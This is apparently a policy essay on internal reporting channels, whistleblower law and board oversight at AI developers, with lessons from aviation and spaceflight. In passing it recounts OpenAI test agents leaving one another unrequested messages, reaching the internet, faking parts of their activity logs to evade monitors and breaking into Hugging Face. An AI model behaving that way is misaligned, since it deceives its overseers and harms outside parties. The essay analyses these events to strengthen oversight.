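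The best evidence in favour of internal channels comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports from employees of listed US companies, using data from NAVEX, the provider that Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one at the 84th percentile, was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent lower settlement costs over three years.

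This does not prove that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits. Companies with considerate managers may get more reports because staff trust them, and fewer lawsuits because they treat people well. But companies with more wrongdoing should also have more to report, which would associate heavy hotline use with more lawsuits. The evidence is more persuasive because heavy use is associated with fewer lawsuits despite this.

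The study offers only limited evidence about dangerous AI models, because most hotline reports concern personnel matters, and lawsuits and fines measure a company's legal troubles, not the chance of a rare disaster. It is most useful as a warning about low report counts. If Anthropic's directors see a quarterly update with no reports, they should not assume that nobody has broken the policy.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed several breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a set of test tasks without clearly updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were mostly technicalities, and Anthropic set a useful example by publishing them.

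Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a more serious lapse. For about 11 months, the company had run chats with contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that there were 133 million such chats and that Anthropic disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for them. The company also withheld an account of another incident. It had asked its model Claude to review the assessment, and Claude's review described the incident as important and publishable in some form.

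The clause should cover a lapse in the filters, because Anthropic promises in the RSP to maintain protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as its existing ones. Anyone who noticed the filters were off could have filed a report. Directors could learn something about the reporting channel by asking, for each lapse the company admits, whether an employee knew about it earlier and what that person did.

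### Findings that break no rule

A noncompliance clause covers breaches of a policy, but an alarming finding may not involve a breach. Suppose the engineer's monitoring is working as the last risk report described, and it shows agents leaving one another messages that nobody told them to write. This may be more dangerous than a two-month gap in monitoring, but she would struggle to name a rule that Anthropic had broken, because no safeguard has failed and nobody has misreported anything.

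She can still raise it in Anthropic's general forum for safety concerns, and most researchers would tell their colleagues. But the RSP would not require anyone to investigate promptly, document the result or mention the matter in the quarterly update to the board, as it would for a noncompliance report.

Some findings that seem to fall outside the reporting rules may still be covered, because risk reports describe so many safeguards. If Anthropic had said in a risk report that its tests ran without internet access, an open connection would be a deviation that it had to track and report. An employee would need to know the risk reports well to make this argument, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to accept it.

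What counts as noncompliance also changes when the company rewrites the policy. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, but since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that Anthropic's models might significantly help threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. A biologist alarmed by that help would have had a strong case under the old wording but has a much weaker one now.

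Anthropic explained that the new threshold better matched the danger it was worried about, and it may be right, since policies written before a technology exists need correcting. After missing a testing deadline by three days in 2024, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that short deadlines had led to rushed work. In both cases the board had a role in approving the change, so directors had a chance to question it. But a staff member who thinks the new rule is unsafe cannot report the company for following it.

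Version 3 of the RSP, released in February 2026, probably widened this gap. Anthropic now separates its own commitments from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It also publishes safety goals that it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Missing one of these goals is not noncompliance if the company reports the failure. Many of the remaining obligations are procedural, such as writing a risk report, sharing it with the right people and obtaining the right approvals. An employee can hold Anthropic to these more easily than to a vague promise of safety, but an alarming finding in a test log is less likely to violate them.

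The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked companies whether their policies explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific rule, separately from breaches of law and of their public safety frameworks. OpenAI's policy clearly covers such concerns, so the team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 could have reported it as unsafe model behaviour without identifying a broken commitment.

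OpenAI's clause has a broader scope but a weaker review, as two of the company's own cases illustrate. Compliance asks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information. In the message board case they were not, because the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know the message board existed. A competent review should have told them. But the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had already informed the people in charge, who reportedly answered that testing had to continue. Compliance could have concluded that the right people had made the decision and closed the matter without telling any independent director.

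Anthropic could keep the duties in its clause and also let any employee mark a concern from the general forum for inclusion in the quarterly update, whether or not it involved a breach. Directors would receive more false alarms, but a list with a sentence on each would take only a few minutes to read. OpenAI could require Compliance to tell the Safety and Security Committee whenever an employee still objects after executives have considered and rejected a safety concern.

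## What the law requires of internal channels and directors

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their reporting clauses, but they have less control over their duties under statutes and corporate law. California requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share what comes through it with directors. New York removed its protections for AI whistleblowers before they took effect. Delaware corporate law, which governs both companies, has no rules specific to AI but requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings them serious news.

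### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The act applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

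The act's special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An on-call responder probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and notices agents leaving one another messages may not. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered because they are not employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53.

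A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a *catastrophic risk* or that the company has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The second ground is often easier to meet, because the act requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the RSP alone might not count.

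The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and evaluators such as METR. It also doesn't mention directors, so an employee who emailed one, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI, would have to argue, probably successfully, that a director has authority over staff.

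An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. In a dispute over whether someone was fired for leaking or for warning the board, this puts most of the burden on the company.

Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. Anthropic's voluntary clause commits the company only to updating the board on reports, and that update could be a single line. A company might argue that a summary satisfies SB 53, but the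 law's wording suggests that directors should see what the employee disclosed.

The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The exception doesn't forbid sharing, however, so an accused executive might still see the report. It also applies only if the employee makes an accusation. If an employee reports that monitoring has been switched off, without knowing that an executive ordered it, the exception doesn't apply. The act doesn't specify who should run the channel, although it would be hard to call a process run by the accused reasonable.

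SB 53's quarterly duty to inform directors covers only what employees submit through the internal channel. The law does not require a company to send its directors every worrying log entry or closed alert. Nothing published suggests that the OpenAI team that noticed models reaching the open internet in late May 2026 filed a report through that channel.

Enforcement of the internal channel is also rather weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but that penalty does not apply to the channel, which is covered in a different part of the act. From January 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature an annual report with anonymised information about employees' disclosures. These reports may give outsiders their first sense of how often covered employees take concerns to the state,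 but not how often they use the companies' own channels.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 removed these protections and a requirement for annual independent audits.

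New York's general labour law still forbids retaliation against workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the RAISE Act does not require a developer to provide an anonymous channel, update people who report concerns or tell its directors anything. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write further rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use that power to restore some of what the legislature dropped. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

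In the European Union, the main text on internal reporting at AI developers is the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to assign board-level responsibility for overseeing serious risks and to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of such a culture, including staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation. These are examples, so a developer that lacks one of them has not necessarily broken the code.

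National laws implementing the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive require companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go straight to a public authority. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act.

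European law protects more people than SB 53 does, but it does not require a company to pass reports to its directors. It also covers only breaches of EU law, so a report of danger is not protected on that ground alone. Many of the researchers who might need the protection work in San Francisco, and someone dismissed there under an American contract probably could not rely on it.

### When the reporting clock starts

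SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

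A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. One could argue that it did, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its tests to elicit hacking, not deception of its monitors. Anyone making this argument would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

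When an incident does qualify, California's 15 days run from "discovering" it, a word the act does not define. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when someone senior recognises it as one, but California's general law of agency suggests otherwise. Under section 2332 of the state's Civil Code, a principal is deemed to know what its agent knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. An on-call responder's job is to assess alerts and pass on the serious ones, so the responder's knowledge would probably count as the company's. That argument is weaker for an employee in another department who notices something odd during unrelated work.

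But the responder may know the facts without understanding what they mean. The staff who traced the alert of 27 June knew that agents were moving through OpenAI's network but thought the test could continue. The clock would start with them if discovery means knowing the facts. If discovery also requires recognising that the facts amount to an incident, the clock might never start, and the company would benefit from failing to see the danger.

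New York's law deals with this better. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo, which describes a 72-hour reporting period that starts when a developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. On its own, that test would favour a company that never decided whether there had been an incident. The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), also starts the 72 hours when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion. The law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

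The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice* sets deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Like California's law, it doesn't specify which employee must be aware. The reporting duty may also not cover some of the most important models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty applies only after a developer has put a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the intrusion.

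The table shows how much the choice of employee matters. It lists when each report would have been due if all three sets of rules had applied to OpenAI in 2026 and had treated the agents' unauthorised activity as reportable from the start. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Whose knowledge starts the clock | California (15 days) | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
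| The internal team, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| The on-call staff, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| The staff leading the full response, 19 July | 3 August | 22 July | 24 July |

If the on-call staff's knowledge counted, New York and the EU would have received a report more than a week before the break-in, and California would have received one a day after the break-in began. If only the later responders' knowledge counted, nobody would have received one in time.

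Knowledge of the May and June signals may also have been so scattered that no single person knew enough to form a reasonable belief, even if the company's employees collectively did. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. It approved an instruction telling jurors to treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have refused to add up employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a company intended to do wrong. A reporting deadline doesn't depend on intent, so the bank's case seems the closer comparison, but a court might not apply it to SB 53.

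Legislators can specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. US health privacy rules treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day that any member of its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. This gives executives a strong reason to hear bad news quickly, whereas a rule that counted only their own knowledge would reward them for staying uninformed.

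The hospital rule might be too strict for AI developers, though. A lost laptop full of patient records is easy to recognise, but strange behaviour by a model often isn't, and a company that feared missing deadlines might report every oddity. A reasonable compromise would be to count only what is known by people whose job includes assessing incidents. That would have included the on-call staff in June, but perhaps not the team in May.

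SB 53's ban on misleading statements has a similar weakness. It exempts a developer's statements about catastrophic risk or compliance if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Executives who repeat a softened summary may well be acting in good faith. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the summary without checking it.

### A board's duty to have a reporting system

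Delaware courts have spent three decades working out when directors are to blame for not knowing about problems in their company. They began with a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations including illegal payments to doctors. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the alleged misconduct. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a small settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system. He also called the shareholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

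The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. In either case, the plaintiff must show bad faith, and even serious carelessness is not enough.

For years, almost no such claim got far. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that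 this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

Boeing's directors faced the same claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to go ahead. According to the complaint, employees could report safety concerns and managers had their own safety review group, but neither had a regular route to the directors. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board heard about it mainly when managers chose to bring it up. After the first crash, the directors largely accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

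Boeing's situation resembles an AI developer's fairly closely. OpenAI has monitors, responders and a Safety Advisory Group, but the *Preparedness Framework* does not specify any event that requires leadership to notify the Safety and Security Committee. The Boeing case shows that a good system below the board does not satisfy the directors' own duty. It did not establish that the directors had breached that duty, because the court was deciding whether to dismiss the case and so assumed that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Blue Bell's case also ended in a settlement.

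The 2023 McDonald's ruling extended the duty to executives. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing some himself. The judge, Travis Laster, held that officers must watch for serious problems within their area of responsibility and deal with them or report them upward. A chief security officer who knowingly hides a grave weakness from the board could therefore be personally liable. The ruling concerned officers, so it would not cover a typical on-call responder or team lead. Laster later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem.

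### Suing the directors of an AI company

A shareholder bringing such a claim usually sues on behalf of the company, and any money recovered goes to the company. Before getting access to internal evidence through the lawsuit, the shareholder must generally use specific facts to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Shareholders can ask to inspect certain company records first, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, largely to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. This limit may matter less when the complaint is that the minutes never mention safety, because shareholders can still inspect the minutes.

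The 2022 SolarWinds ruling is probably the best guide to how an AI company would defend itself. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. Shareholders complained that the board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for more than two years before the attack. The judge dismissed the case, finding that poor reporting between a committee and its board did not amount to bad faith, and that the directors had not let the company break any law by failing to guard against hackers.

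OpenAI and Anthropic both have some form of board-level reporting on safety, so a claim that they utterly failed to set one up would probably lose. A claim that directors ignored warnings would need evidence that the warnings reached them. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the signals of May and June or about the two employees who asked for better monitoring. The McDonald's ruling might have required the executives who received those employees' emails to report them upward, but they would be liable for not doing so only if they acted in bad faith, so an executive who honestly judged that the tests could go ahead would have a good defence.

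SB 53 may make these claims somewhat easier. A large developer that breaches its own safety framework now breaks California law, and judges are more willing to find bad faith when directors knowingly let a company break the law than when they accept a business risk. The quarterly disclosures also create a record of what directors received, so a director who sees three reports of the same broken safeguard and does nothing can no longer claim not to have known.

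Both companies are also organised as *public benefit corporations*. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This would seem to strengthen the duty to hear about danger, and a court could reasonably treat safety as mission critical when a charter makes it part of the mission. In October 2025 OpenAI went further, committing to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding questions of safety and security.

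But Delaware gives the public no right to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2 percent. It is unsettled whether this minimum would also apply to a claim that directors had no reporting system, which any shareholder in an ordinary company can bring. Shareholders also have to show harm to the company, and an incident that injures outsiders may cost the company little unless someone else sues it first.

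The OpenAI Foundation, as a nonprofit, has no shareholders, so enforcement falls mainly to attorneys general. They may find it easier to use laws that don't require them to prove that directors acted in bad faith. The caption of the California Attorney General's November complaint against the Foundation and the operating company cites two of these, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Associated Press reports that he wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices he considers dangerous.

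### The case for internal audit

Directors could do more than the law requires by employing internal auditors to check what managers tell them, as Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors test whether a company's controls work and report to the board, usually through a committee, instead of to the managers they examine. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have them.

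Schuett uses a standard risk management model with three lines. The first is the teams that build and release a product, who manage its risks. The second is specialists who advise and challenge those teams, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two for the board. Schuett argues that auditors could identify practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

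At OpenAI, an auditor might have compared a list of every test in which models could use software tools with a list of the tests the company monitored. The gaps would have been obvious, and the directors would have heard about them without an employee complaint. An auditor could also sample closed alerts each month and ask who learned of each one. If somebody had done this for the 27 June alert within a week, the responders of 5 July might have known about the message board.

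That is optimistic, because auditors usually follow an annual plan and look at events months later. They are better at noticing that a company has no rule for passing on alerts than at catching a particular alert in time. The salaries would be a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. Finding people who understand both auditing and frontier models would be harder, since the best candidates may already work on the safety teams. Audits also take engineers' and responders' time, and staff who expect auditors to read their notes may write less down.

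Auditors can miss serious problems too. Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. An investigation for the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that the auditors had generally rated the relevant controls as effective. They had checked whether the bank had procedures for catching such misconduct but not why so much of it was happening. Auditors of AI companies could make the same mistake by confirming that a company had held every review its safety policy required without asking whether the reviews found anything.

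Internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, as evaluators such as METR depend on it for access. The usual remedy is for a board committee, not the chief executive, to appoint the head of audit, set the budget and approve any dismissal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do this, which would give it its own regular source of information inside the company.

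## Aviation and spaceflight: confidential reporting and just culture

An internal auditor can bring a finding to one company's directors, but other companies may face the same danger without knowing it. After a crash in 1974, US aviation built a system for sharing such findings.

On 1 December that year, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 nautical miles away. The captain took this to mean that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet. His chart showed that altitude close to the airport, but it also gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for where he was. The aircraft hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

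A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and landed safely. They reported it through a programme United had started that January, in which pilots could report anonymously and were promised they would not be punished. According to the 1975 report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, United then contacted the control tower at Dulles and asked several of its other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, change anything. It sent its own crews a reminder to check minimum altitudes, which TWA's pilots never saw.

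No system existed for passing such details to other airlines, as NASA notes in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), but the FAA already knew about the underlying confusion. TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 that pilots and controllers needed to agree on what a clearance allowed, and had called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it about six months later. A better reporting system would mainly have helped with United's finding, which stayed mostly inside the airline. TWA's warning had reached the regulator, which did too little about it.

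### How the reporting system works

Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA announced a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so reporting your own mistakes to it was risky. It soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which had no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976, run by NASA and funded by the FAA.

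Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below her assigned altitude. She fills in a form, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They may phone her for more details. Her name is on a separate strip of the form, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to her as proof that she reported. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, removes anything else that could identify her and eventually destroys the original report. If other pilots could meet the same hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, but they cannot order a fix.

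The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of her mistake some other way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not show that she is unfit to fly, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

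The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached. This stops people from using the system to escape the consequences of serious harm. Excluding accidents loses little information, since investigators will examine them anyway. The system is most useful for near misses, which outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

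### What the reports have achieved

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It averaged 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) gives 9,881 for April 2026, about half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA issued 52 alerts that month, or one for every 190 reports. People also file reports for reasons other than immunity. The pilots' association AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42 percent of reports did not involve breaking a rule.

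Nobody knows how many accidents confidential reporting has prevented. In *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), NASA wrote that its reporting system had saved lives "without any doubt", but by 2026 it was calling the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The later statement is more careful, because flying has become much safer since 1976 for several reasons. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* credits this technology with helping to cut crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

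Individual repairs are easier to trace. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. An FAA office corrected a chart after another alert. Both changes are minor, but a misleading chart also contributed to the fatal crash of Flight 514.

The best recent evidence that reporting alone cannot prevent accidents is the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that several reporting systems already held accounts of close calls there between helicopters and aeroplanes. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when the two came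 close, using data from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

The FAA did not analyse the data well enough or act on recommendations from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Pilots and controllers had reported the danger, but nobody with the authority to move the helicopter route put the reports together and acted. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in July 2026, when different teams had each seen part of what the agents were doing.

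Controllers also had an automated alert for aircraft on converging paths. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of these alerts are a nuisance. In the half-hour before the collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, and it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The NTSB recommended alerts that show how serious a conflict is. On-call responders at AI companies who receive many harmless alerts need the same help, because telling them to be more vigilant will probably achieve little.

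### Who deserves punishment

Legal immunity protects a pilot from the regulator but not from her employer. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which an organisation encourages people to give safety information and even rewards them for it. People must also know where the organisation draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He thought punishing every error would silence staff, but he also opposed a blanket amnesty, because staff would find it unfair for reckless colleagues to go unpunished.

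One test he recommended is to imagine a colleague with similar training in the person's place. If the colleague would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual is pointless, and the organisation should look at the circumstances.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had studied errors in aircraft maintenance, turned the idea into a procedure for managers. His model has three categories. *Human error* is a slip or lapse, in which someone does not do what they meant to. Managers should console the person and fix whatever made the slip likely. *At-risk behaviour* is a choice that increases risk, such as skipping a check that everybody skips, made by someone who does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. Managers should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut. *Recklessness* is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk,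 and deserves punishment.

Marx wanted managers to judge the behaviour rather than its result. A reckless mechanic should face discipline even if the aircraft lands safely, while a careful one should not, even if a slip causes a crash. Hindsight makes this difficult.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is on duty overnight when a monitor flags a hacking test because its agents have contacted an unfamiliar server. The test continues, and by morning the agents have copied data from a small business.

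In one version, the engineer meant to stop the test but stopped another with an almost identical name. This is human error, so the company should reassure her, give its tests more distinct names and add a confirmation step to the software.

In another version, she had seen thirty such alerts, all harmless. Her team usually left them until morning because restarting a test wasted two days of computing, so she did not open the logs. This is at-risk behaviour, and most of her colleagues would have done the same. A manager should explain the danger to the whole team and reduce the computing time lost when a test is stopped. Dismissing her would leave the habit in place and teach her colleagues not to admit to it.

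She might instead have opened the logs, seen the agents using a stolen password on what she believed was a real company's server, and let them continue so she could meet a deadline. That would be reckless, and she would deserve punishment even if the agents had copied nothing.

By these standards, nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its on-call staff were reckless when they let a test continue on 27 June 2026.

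### Who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that such categories look more objective than they are. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that who draws the line in an organisation matters more than where they draw it. Whether the engineer was reckless depends on what she understood at the time, and someone has to judge that afterwards, already knowing that the data was stolen.

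The records might show only that she opened the alert and closed it forty seconds later. If her manager had told the team to avoid restarts, he would have reason to call her reckless, because calling her behaviour at-risk would prompt an investigator to examine his instructions. A prosecutor, a colleague and the owner of the small business might each reach a different conclusion.

A federal appeals court also drew this line for pilots in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), when it upheld the suspension of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming and claimed immunity because he had reported it. The court reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of milk has acted inadvertently, but someone who deliberately puts the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if he never meant to spill it. On that reasoning, the immunity clearly covers human error but may not cover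 all at-risk behaviour, which involves a choice.

The categories are still useful despite Dekker's objection, because somebody must decide and would probably do so more arbitrarily without them. But his objection does show that it matters who decides. Many US airlines also run their own reporting programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA decides by consensus whether to accept a report and how to respond, so no party can decide alone. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company decided for itself that its policies were clear and that the researchers had broken them.

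### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA of this danger in a conference call. With far colder weather forecast, they recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch.

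NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the evidence. It was incomplete, because the seals had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and during the break one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and sent NASA a written recommendation to launch.

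Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers' warning earlier that night. NASA's managers at Marshall regarded the question as settled at their level, and did not tell the officials who made the final decision that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. The presidential commission under William Rogers, which investigated the accident, concluded that those officials would probably not have launched had they known all the facts.

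A committee of the House of Representatives reviewed the same evidence and, unlike the commission, blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. NASA headquarters had received a briefing on the damaged seals in August 1985 and let flights continue. Both accounts can be right, because the top officials knew about the general problem but not about the engineers' objection to launching in that day's cold.

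In 1987 NASA set up a confidential reporting system for its own staff and contractors, modelled on ASRS. Such a system, whose analysts take several days to read a report, would have been too slow on the night before the Challenger launch, but it might have helped six months earlier, when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a loss of life. When a decision is due the next morning, the people in charge need a rule that any unresolved objection goes to them along with the recommendation. An AI company could apply the same rule to the release of a model.

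### Boeing's unused channels

Boeing had formal channels for raising concerns, but many employees did not trust them. After two crashes of its 737 MAX, which also led to a court ruling on its directors' duties, Congress ordered an independent review of the company's safety culture. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, surveyed employees and interviewed more than 250 people. They began work well before a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and published their report seven weeks after the blowout, in February 2024.

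The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety. Boeing had policies on just culture and a reporting portal called Speak Up, but employees doubted that the company would keep reports confidential and protect the people who made them. Many preferred to tell their own manager, which works well with a good manager but not when the concern is about the manager.

The panel examined Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. An employee can lose a raise without anyone mentioning the report she filed, so a written ban on retaliation will not reassure her unless someone outside her chain of command checks such decisions.

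Boeing said that submissions to Speak Up rose by more than 500 percent in early 2024 compared with the year before. Employees may have come to trust the portal more, or the blowout may have given them more to worry about. Regulators, like manufacturers, can have trouble getting staff to report problems. According to the Washington Examiner, the NTSB heard that the FAA's own air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad."

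### What AI companies share with aviation

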